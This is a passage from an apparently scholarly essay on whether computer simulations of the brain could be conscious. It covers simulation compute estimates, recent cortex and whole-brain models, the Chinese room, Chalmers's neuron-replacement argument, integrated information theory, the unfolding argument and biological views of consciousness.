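Bostrom's premise about computing power fails if each brain costs so much that even a very advanced civilisation could run only a few histories. Suppose it devotes one planet-sized computer to the task for 1,000 years, or about 3 × 10¹⁰ seconds, and spends nothing on simulating the surroundings. A history contains about 1.5 × 10²⁰ seconds of human life. If each brain needs R operations a second, the number of histories is

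(10⁴² × 3 × 10¹⁰) / (1.5 × 10²⁰ × R) = 2 × 10³² / R

| Detail included | Operations per second for one brain (R) | Multiple of the neurons-only estimate | Histories in 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons only | 1.8 × 10¹⁴ | 1 | 10¹⁸ |
| Glia, costing as much as the neurons | 3.6 × 10¹⁴ | 2 | 6 × 10¹⁷ |
| Glia, costing 100 times as much | 1.8 × 10¹⁶ | 100 | 10¹⁶ |
| Spiking network (level 4) | 10¹⁸ | 6,000 | 2 × 10¹⁴ |
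| Ion channels and currents (level 5) | 10²² | 60 million | 20 billion |
| Neurotransmitters and other small molecules (level 6) | 10²⁵ | 60 billion | 20 million |
| States of protein complexes (level 8) | 10²⁷ | 6 trillion | 200,000 |
| Single molecules (level 10) | 10⁴³ | 6 × 10²⁸ | None |

The multiples are rough, partly because the roadmap's method recalculates everything at each time step, while the neurons-only estimate counts an operation only when a signal arrives. If we require at least 1,000 histories, the premise fails once simulating a brain takes more than about 2 × 10²⁹ operations a second. That limit is a thousand trillion times the neurons-only estimate and two trillion times Bostrom's highest figure. More computers or more time would raise the limit in proportion.

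A simulation that included the thalamus, the brainstem, glia and neuromodulators would still fall far below that limit, but one that included every molecule would far exceed it. Simulating a brain's molecules would take 10⁴³ operations for each second of brain activity, so a planet-sized computer could run one brain at only a tenth of its natural speed. A single history would take it about 50 trillion years, more than 3,000 times the age of the universe, although a billion such computers could finish in 50,000 years. So much detail may also be unnecessary. Sandberg calculated in 2016, from the minimum energy needed to erase a bit, that the brain performs at most about 2 × 10²² irreversible operations a second. Carlsmith does not regard this kind of argument as conclusive, but it suggests that a simulation of every molecule would use most of its computation on chemistry that plays no part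 in the brain's information processing.

If experience is a field, no amount of computing power would create minds in a program. A civilisation could still build devices that generate the right field, but it would need one for each person. Godfrey-Smith argues that simulated minds would take few resources to create only if software can be conscious. He also doubts that anyone would want to create so many deceived people for research or entertainment, which is a reason to accept Bostrom's second statement regardless of the resources required. Chalmers, by contrast, puts the probability that we live in a simulation at about 25%.

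### What simulations of the cortex have contained

In 2025 Wang and colleagues published a model of the mouse visual cortex. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, the team trained an artificial neural network on recordings of about 67,000 neurons in mice watching films, so that it could predict the activity of each neuron. One part of the network computes what image reached the mouse's eye. Another represents the mouse's behaviour, such as how fast it was moving. A central part processes the two together, and a final part converts the result into the activity of individual neurons. The model predicts responses to new films, and its artificial neurons came to respond most strongly to the same positions and orientations as the real ones.

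This model has no component representing the thalamus, but it was trained on recordings from mice with a working thalamus, so it could have learned the effects of the thalamus from the data. Its success therefore doesn't show that visual processing can do without a thalamus. The model also doesn't copy the wiring of the cortex. Zanichelli and colleagues distinguish a simulation, which matches a system's outputs, from an emulation, which produces them by the same internal causes. By that definition, Wang's model is a simulation, so its success is little evidence about experience if experience depends on the brain's mechanism.

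The 2024 version of the Blue Brain Project's model of rat cortex simulates 4.2 million individual neurons, with realistic branches and ion channels, joined by 14.2 billion synapses. The model covers only 36 cubic millimetres of tissue, so its neurons lack most of the input they would receive in a living rat. The team made up for this with random background stimulation, and imitated the movement of a whisker by injecting current into the cells that carry signals from the thalamus. The resulting activity resembled recordings from living animals.

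This is close to the simple substitute that would make the thalamus dispensable, and it kept the simulated cortex realistically active. But a realistic firing pattern in a small piece of cortex does not show that experience is possible without the other functions the thalamus has in theories of thalamocortical loops.

Lu and colleagues simulated a whole human brain, with 86 billion neurons and 47.8 trillion synapses, on about 14,000 graphics processors. It ran at least 65 times more slowly than a real brain. They used brain scans to set the density of neurons and the probability of connections in cubes of tissue 3 millimetres across, a resolution too coarse to show the wiring of a thin structure like the thalamic reticular nucleus. Only excitatory neurons had long-range connections, so the model also lacked the pathway through which the basal ganglia inhibit the thalamus. A simulation can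 therefore include every brain region and still omit circuits that are important in theories of consciousness.

Zanichelli and colleagues call a model "whole brain" if it includes at least 90% of the brain's neurons. The cortex and cerebellum together have about 99% of them, so a model could meet this definition without a thalamus, brainstem or basal ganglia.

### What a partial simulation might feel

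If experience depends on thalamocortical loops, a detailed model of the cortex alone would lack part of the mechanism, even if it predicted recordings well. If the thalamus is only an enabling condition, adding a crude source of input to the cortical model might be enough.

If Merker is right that about a million neurons could hold the brain's best estimate of its situation, an ordinary computer could run a model of them. But the model would also need input from the cortex, which in a person works out what is there before the thalamic site receives the result. A simulation would therefore have to include the cortex or replay signals recorded from one.

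If the brainstem is enough for consciousness, a fairly small simulation might feel distress or comfort. The brainstem has only part of the billion neurons outside the cortex and cerebellum. Hala Point, a machine with brain-inspired chips that Intel supplied to Sandia National Laboratories, already has room for 1.15 billion neurons and 128 billion synapses. That is roughly 110 synapses per neuron, about what Lu and colleagues assumed for the brainstem, although real brainstem neurons may have many more.

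Even if a computer had room for all the neurons, researchers would still need to know how to connect them. The largest synapse-level map of human brain tissue covers about one cubic millimetre of cortex, and in its original release human checkers had corrected only 104 of roughly 16,000 cells. A simulated brainstem would probably also need a simulated body, since Merker and Solms hold that the brainstem's job is to deal with the body's needs.

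Anyone worried about causing suffering in a simulation should therefore pay more attention to which circuits it contains than to its size. Yamazaki's simulated cerebellum had 68 billion neurons, four times as many as a human cortex, but evidence from people born without a cerebellum suggests that it would contribute little to experience. A simulation of a working brainstem would be a more serious concern, even with less than a sixtieth as many neurons.

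## Whether a digital computer can stand in for a parallel brain

Most brain simulations run on conventional computers, which calculate in sequence much of what a brain does all at once. In Lu and colleagues' simulation of a whole human brain, for example, each processor handled about six million neurons. If experience depends on neurons physically acting on one another at the same time, such a simulation might lack it even if it included every part of the brain.

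### Computing a parallel network one unit at a time

A serial computer can compute whatever a digital parallel network computes, given enough memory and time. For example, a network might have three units, A, B and C, that are each on (1) or off (0) and all update at the same moment. A copies C's previous state, B copies A's previous state, and C turns on if exactly one of A and B was on.

A serial computer gives the wrong result if it updates the units in turn. Suppose only A is on at the start. The computer sets A to C's value, which is 0. B then copies A's new value instead of its old one, and C stays off because A and B are both off. All three units are now off permanently. To avoid this, the computer saves the old values, calculates each new value from them, and replaces the old state only once it has all three new values.

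| Step | Parallel network (A, B, C) | Serial, with saved values | Serial, without saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0 |
| 1 | 0, 1, 1 | 0, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 0 |
| 2 | 1, 0, 1 | 1, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 0 |
| 3 | 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 0 |

The serial computer needs at least three calculations for each step of the network, but it goes through the same states in the same order. The method works for any number of units. A brain is harder to copy because it has no common clock and its voltages vary continuously. A computer has to approximate it by dividing time into short steps and rounding the values.

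This settles what a serial computer can calculate, but not what it can experience. If experience depends only on which states follow which, the serial computer has the same experience as the network. But it may have none if experience depends on the units affecting one another directly.

The equivalence is a problem for anyone who thinks both that the cortex is conscious because it is massively parallel and that a computer simulation of it would be conscious. A serial computer running the simulation would not be massively parallel. If the program only has to represent the parallelism, then consciousness depends on the pattern of states, which a serial process can also produce.

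### The Chinese room and the Chinese gym

Three philosophers argued about parallel machines in a pair of articles in January 1990. In *Is the Brain's Mind a Computer Program?*, Searle (1990) argues that running the right program is not enough to have a mind. He imagines someone who knows no Chinese sitting in a room and following an English rule book for matching Chinese symbols with other Chinese symbols. To people outside, the answers look like a native speaker's. The person has run the program but understands no Chinese, so Searle concludes that no computer understands Chinese just by running a program.

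Churchland and Churchland (1990), in *Could a Machine Think?*, agree that the Chinese room does not understand Chinese, but they expect more of machines built like brains. They stress that nervous systems process signals in parallel, as when the retina sends signals to the lateral geniculate nucleus, which is in the thalamus, not the cortex. In a layered parallel network, adding units to a layer does not lengthen the computation, and losing a few connections does little harm. The Churchlands also argue that such a network need not work by following rules for symbols, which is the kind of process the Chinese room argument is about.

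Searle's answer was the Chinese gym, a hall full of English speakers who each do the job of one unit in a parallel network. Nobody in the gym understands Chinese, and Searle thinks the gym as a whole doesn't either. He adds that a serial machine can compute anything a parallel machine can, so if the person in the Chinese room doesn't understand Chinese by doing the computation, neither does a gym that does the same computation.

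Churchland and Churchland reply that a brain understands English although no single neuron does. They also calculate that a gym with one person per neuron and one child per connection would need 10¹⁴ people, the population of more than 10,000 Earths. They would expect such a system to think if someone built it with all the brain's pathways, but they could not guarantee it.

Searle is right that running a program in parallel does not change what it computes. But a parallel machine might still have a mind for physical reasons, and Searle allows for this. He accepts that a big enough gym might have mental features that the people in it lack, and says only that computation would not explain them. Churchland and Churchland show only that parallel hardware is much faster at tasks such as recognising a predator.

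Their better argument is that intuition can mislead us here. A man waving a magnet in a dark room produces electromagnetic waves, and light consists of such waves, yet the room stays dark because he is waving the magnet too slowly, by a factor of about 10¹⁵. A critic in the 1860s might have concluded from the dark room that light could not be electromagnetic. Someone who finds it obvious that a gym full of people could not think may be making the same mistake. Searle answers that electromagnetic waves have physical effects, whereas symbols have none of their own. This is a fair point about programs on paper, but a running computer is a physical object, and its physical organisation might matter.

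### Replacing a brain one neuron at a time

Chalmers (1995), in *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia*, offers a positive argument that what a brain is made of does not matter. He relies on the idea of functional organisation, which consists of a system's parts, the states each part can be in, and how each part's next state depends on the others and on inputs from outside. The argument runs as follows:

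1. Suppose a silicon copy of someone's brain has the same detailed functional organisation but no experience.
2. Between the person and the copy lies a series of brains, each with one more neuron replaced by a chip that does exactly the same job. All of them behave identically.
3. Somewhere along the series experience disappears, either at a single step or gradually.
4. A sudden disappearance is implausible. One neuron would make the difference between rich experience and none, and no known law of nature has such a jump in it.
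5. Gradual fading is implausible too. Someone halfway along, whom Chalmers calls Joe, might see only pale pink at a basketball game while sincerely describing the players' bright red uniforms. Joe would be rational and attentive, yet wrong about nearly everything he was experiencing.
6. The silicon copy therefore probably has experiences after all.

Chalmers argues that this is plausible, not that it is proven. People who deny their own blindness do seem badly wrong about their experience, but he points out that their reasoning is impaired and Joe's is not. Searle had imagined instead that the patient goes blind and is horrified to hear their own voice reporting a red object. Chalmers answers that the horror would be a new mental state with nothing in the brain to support it, because the remaining neurons would be doing what they always did.

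Even if the argument succeeds, the copy's experiences might differ from the original's. Chalmers therefore adds a second thought experiment, in which a switch connects a person's brain to either a neural circuit or its silicon equivalent. If the two circuits produced different experiences, flipping the switch could change the person's experience from red to blue and back without the person noticing.

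Chalmers also extends the argument from parallel systems to serial ones. He imagines replacing the neurons with tiny people, who then take over one another's jobs and keep written records of each neuron's state, until one person does all the work. This is the same serial method used for the three-unit network, with written records in place of saved values. Chalmers thinks experience would survive as long as the causal organisation did. That condition is demanding, because in the original network A acts on B directly, while in the one-person version A's record affects B's only when the person reads it and writes down the result. Critics can accept replacing every neuron with a chip and still reject the move to a single person.

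The argument applies equally to neurons in the thalamus and the cortex, so it is no reason to leave the thalamus out of a simulation.

### Milliseconds and brain waves

Godfrey-Smith rejects the claim that behaviour stays exactly the same. A chip might respond a millisecond later than the neuron it replaces, so a hand might end up a millimetre from where it would have been. He therefore thinks that the idea of a "perfect" copy is ill-defined, and that copies can only be more or less similar to the original. As the replacements add up, both behaviour and experience could change, at first a little and then a lot.

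Small differences in timing could matter because a neuron that fires slightly later joins the activity of a different group of cells. Godfrey-Smith draws on the fly researcher Bruno van Swinderen, who thinks that spikes and large-scale electrical oscillations influence each other. The oscillations help to set when neurons fire, so Godfrey-Smith thinks a machine would have to realise them physically instead of only representing them.

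The best functionalist answer is that brains already tolerate such differences. Chalmers notes that the molecules in a brain change constantly, and nobody supposes that this changes the colours we experience without our noticing. Kanai and Ma (2026), in *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness*, assume more generally that small differences in organisation can produce only small differences in experience, so a close copy of a brain would have an experience close to the original's. They accept that if tiny physical differences had large effects on experience, a simulation would have to reproduce those too.

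Another problem for Godfrey-Smith is that Joe's behaviour must change as much as his experience does. If Joe's reds had faded to pink and the only outward sign was a delay of a few milliseconds, he would still be badly mistaken about what he saw. To avoid this, the chips would have to alter his abilities substantially. They could do so by failing to reproduce the oscillations, but then Joe would no longer have the same functional organisation, and Chalmers's principle would not apply to him. The principle might therefore be true without implying anything about ordinary computers.

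### A statue that turns from bronze to gold

Mogensen (2025), in *How to resist the Fading Qualia Argument*, accepts for the sake of argument that the chips work perfectly, and looks for a third possibility besides experience disappearing suddenly or fading. If experience is a kind of brain activity, then as chips replace neurons it becomes unclear whether the activity still counts as *brain* activity, because nothing determines how much of a brain has to consist of neurons. There is then no fact about whether Joe, the person whose neurons are being replaced, has his original experience, and he definitely has no other, such as a paler version of it. He is therefore never a conscious person who is wrong about what he experiences.

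Mogensen compares this to a bronze statue of Aristotle whose admirers replace the bronze with gold, a tiny piece at a time. At some point it becomes unclear whether there is still a bronze of Aristotle on the pedestal, but there is never a bronze of anybody else.

Some philosophers think that vague words have sharp boundaries that nobody can discover. On that view, one replacement does end Joe's experience. Mogensen offers a second comparison to make this seem less strange. If someone writes "Teru is wearing brightly colored yellow socks" again and again, pressing more lightly each time, the writing gets fainter, but it still describes bright yellow socks until there is no sentence left. Joe's experience might similarly present bright colours until the replacement that ends it.

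The reply also needs Mogensen's proposal that no part of an experience is conscious except as part of the whole. Otherwise, if a surgeon replaced all of Joe's visual neurons before any others, it seems that Joe would lose his sight and keep his hearing without noticing. Under the proposal, his hearing becomes unclear along with his sight. Chalmers himself accepts a version of this holism. A theorist like Lamme, who thinks local feedback in the visual areas is enough for seeing, would reject it, but would also expect people to have some experiences they cannot report. That undermines Chalmers's assumption that rational people are generally right about what they experience.

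Mogensen shows that tying experience to neurons is a consistent position, but not that it is true. A functionalist can reply using the same statue of Aristotle. Replacing its bronze with gold changes the metal but not the shape, so if experience is more like the shape, it survives the replacement. Mogensen's comparison therefore works only for someone who already thinks the material matters.

### Integrated information in a conventional computer

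According to integrated information theory, consciousness depends on how the physical parts of a system constrain one another. The units in the three-unit network do this, since cutting off any one of them changes what the others do. When a serial computer runs the same network, it stores the three values in memory cells that don't act on one another. A processor reads one cell and writes to another, and the same circuits could run an unrelated program. Tononi and Koch conclude that such a computer would have almost no experience, even if it simulated a human brain perfectly.

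In 2024, Findlay and colleagues argued in more detail that a computer with a stored program can do everything another system does without sharing its experience, as Kanai and Ma explain. Adding processors would not be enough to change this, just as adding separate pairs of units does not raise phi. But a machine whose parts influenced one another as neurons do could have a high phi, so the theory does not restrict experience to living tissue.

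Kanai and Ma question treating individual pieces of hardware as the units, because a combination of several pieces might better reflect the computer's own organisation. Integrated information theory allows a system to be conscious at only one level of detail, the one with the highest phi. Kanai and Ma do not claim to have refuted this rule, but they point out that if it is wrong, a computer with little integration among its circuits might still be conscious at the level of the simulated neurons.

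### The unfolding argument

In 2019, Doerig and colleagues raised a more general objection to theories of this kind. The three-unit network contains loops, but an engineer can build a version without any. To reproduce ten steps, the engineer lays out three units for the starting state and three more for each step, 33 in all, with signals running only forward from one layer to the next. This "unfolded" network produces the same states in the same order, but its phi is zero because it has no loops.

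In principle, a brain could be unfolded in the same way over a limited time. The unfolded brain would answer every question as the original did, including questions about what it was experiencing. Since researchers learn about experience mainly from what people say and do, tests of this kind could not show that the original was conscious and the unfolded version was not. Doerig and colleagues conclude that theories which treat the two differently are either false or beyond the reach of science. The argument also challenges Lamme's theory, which holds that feedback is essential to consciousness.

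A defender can reply that every human brain has feedback, so researchers can test these theories on people and then extend them to machines, much as physicists extend laws tested on Earth to the inside of stars. Kanai and Ma answer instead that someone who opens up the two networks can tell them apart. Keeping B switched off in the original affects every later step, while in the unfolded version the engineer would have to switch off a different unit in each layer to get the same effect. This shows that the mechanisms differ, but not that the difference matters to experience.

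The objection is also awkward for functionalists. Suppose the three-unit network receives a yes-or-no input at each step. Ten steps then allow 2¹⁰, or 1,024, possible input sequences, and a hundred steps allow about 10³⁰. A table that listed the right output for every sequence would pass any test based on outputs. If outputs were all that mattered, the table would be as conscious as the system it copied. Few functionalists accept this, so most also have to say which internal organisation matters.

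### A computed field and a computer that reports experience

On a field theory like Ward and Guevara's, simulating a brain's electromagnetic field does not produce that field. A computer's chips generate fields, but these depend on the layout of the circuits and the currents in them, and would not resemble the field of the simulated brain.

The usual objection is that the simulated brain would still say it was conscious. If fields influence when neurons fire, the program can calculate that influence, and the simulated person will describe a red apple just as a real person would. The field theorist says this report is false, yet it results from the same sequence of steps as a real person's report. If those steps can produce a mistaken belief in experience, it looks like a coincidence that they produce a true one in real people.

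A field theorist can answer that the reports have different causes, because the field itself helps to produce a person's report, while in the computer a number takes the field's place. This reply is reasonable, but it works only if the field affects the neurons. If it has no effect, then experience plays no part in anyone's reports of it, and the theory faces the same difficulty with people as with computers.

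### Biological and computational views since 2025

Milinkovic and Aru accept that brains compute but deny that ordinary computers do so in the relevant way, a position they call biological computationalism. (Aru also helped to develop dendritic integration theory.) They argue that in a brain, discrete spikes occur within continuously changing physical processes, activity at each scale depends on activity at the others, and a limited energy supply shapes all of it. They conclude that the program cannot be separated from the tissue that runs it. If the scales do depend on each other in this way, a brain lacks the scale separation that the *Whole Brain Emulation* roadmap relies on. On their view, an artificial system might still be conscious, but it would have to be a new kind of physical machine rather than new software.

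Anil Seth defends a form of biological naturalism, a term Searle had used for his own view. In *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism*, Ma and Kanai (2026) group Seth with those who connect consciousness to metabolism and to how living things maintain themselves. On this view, a simulated brain might lack something essential even if it reproduced every spike, because a simulated cell does not keep itself alive. Ma and Kanai reply that Seth's side must explain what living processes contribute and why nothing else could contribute it. That is fair, but functionalists have a similar question to answer, since they have not agreed on which organisation produces experience.

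Ma and Kanai's own view, intrinsic computational functionalism, is an attempt to meet Searle's complaint that computation exists only in the eye of an observer. Searle pointed out that a person could interpret the symbols in the Chinese room as moves in a chess game. Similarly, someone could read the same series of voltages as Beethoven's Fifth or as stock prices. Ma and Kanai agree that such labels cannot make anything conscious. They set two conditions for any computation that could:

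- **It belongs to the system itself.** Renaming the system's parts or states makes no difference to whether the computation is there.
- **Its parts constrain one another.** Changing one part alters what the others go on to do, in ways that reveal how the system is organised.

A bimetallic strip, which bends when it warms, meets the first condition because it bends regardless of what anyone calls it. It fails the second because, described simply, it has only one changing quantity. A lookup table also fails the second. The two conditions are minimum requirements, and Ma and Kanai do not think that meeting them makes a system conscious.

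Choosing what to measure still involves human judgement. Ma and Kanai answer that, unlike a label, a choice of variables can be wrong about how a system behaves, because it leads to predictions that experiments may contradict. This is a good reply to the claim that all descriptions of a computer are equally arbitrary, but it doesn't settle which of several accurate descriptions matters for experience.

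Kanai and Ma apply the view to simulated brains. They prove that if experience depends only on this kind of organisation, any system with the same organisation as a conscious brain has the same experience. They note that the proof follows almost immediately from the definitions, but it shows that calling a system "only a simulation" is not an argument unless the critic names something the computer lacks. Their view leaves open whether a conventional computer could have the right organisation.

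### How much depends on where experience arises

None of these positions depends on the cortex in particular. If the thalamus or the brainstem turned out to be part of the mechanism, a copy would have to include it too, but that would seldom change whether a computer could be the copy.

| Position | Could a complete brain simulation on a conventional computer be conscious? | What would change if the thalamus were a constitutive part? |
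|---|---|---|
| Chalmers's functionalism | Yes, if it preserves the causal organisation | The copy must include the thalamus's organisation |
| Intrinsic computational functionalism | Possibly | The same |
| Integrated information theory | Almost certainly not | A conscious machine would need physical counterparts of the thalamic loops |
| Godfrey-Smith's view | Probably not | The machine's oscillations might have to involve those loops |
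| Field theory | No | It could change which field an engineer has to build |
| Biological computationalism | No | The new kind of machine would need a thalamus too |
| Biological naturalism | Probably not | Little, since the living processes occur throughout the brain |

Location matters most to Ward and Guevara, who identify experience with a field in the thalamus. If they are right, a device that reproduced only the cortex's field would not reproduce the conscious one. For a functionalist, location matters less than whether the thalamus is part of what makes up consciousness or only enables it, because that determines whether a simple substitute for the thalamus would be enough.
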